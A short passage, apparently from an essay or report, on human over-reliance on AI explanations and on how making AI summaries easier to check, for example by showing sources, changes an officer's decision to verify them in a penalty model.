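None of these remedies makes the check itself easier. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations from an AI can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Showing a summary's sources beside the text would make it easier to check. In the penalty calculation, reducing the burden of a check from 1.5 to 0.3 would lead an officer to order one at any risk of error between 15 and 97 per cent, even with most of the blame shared.
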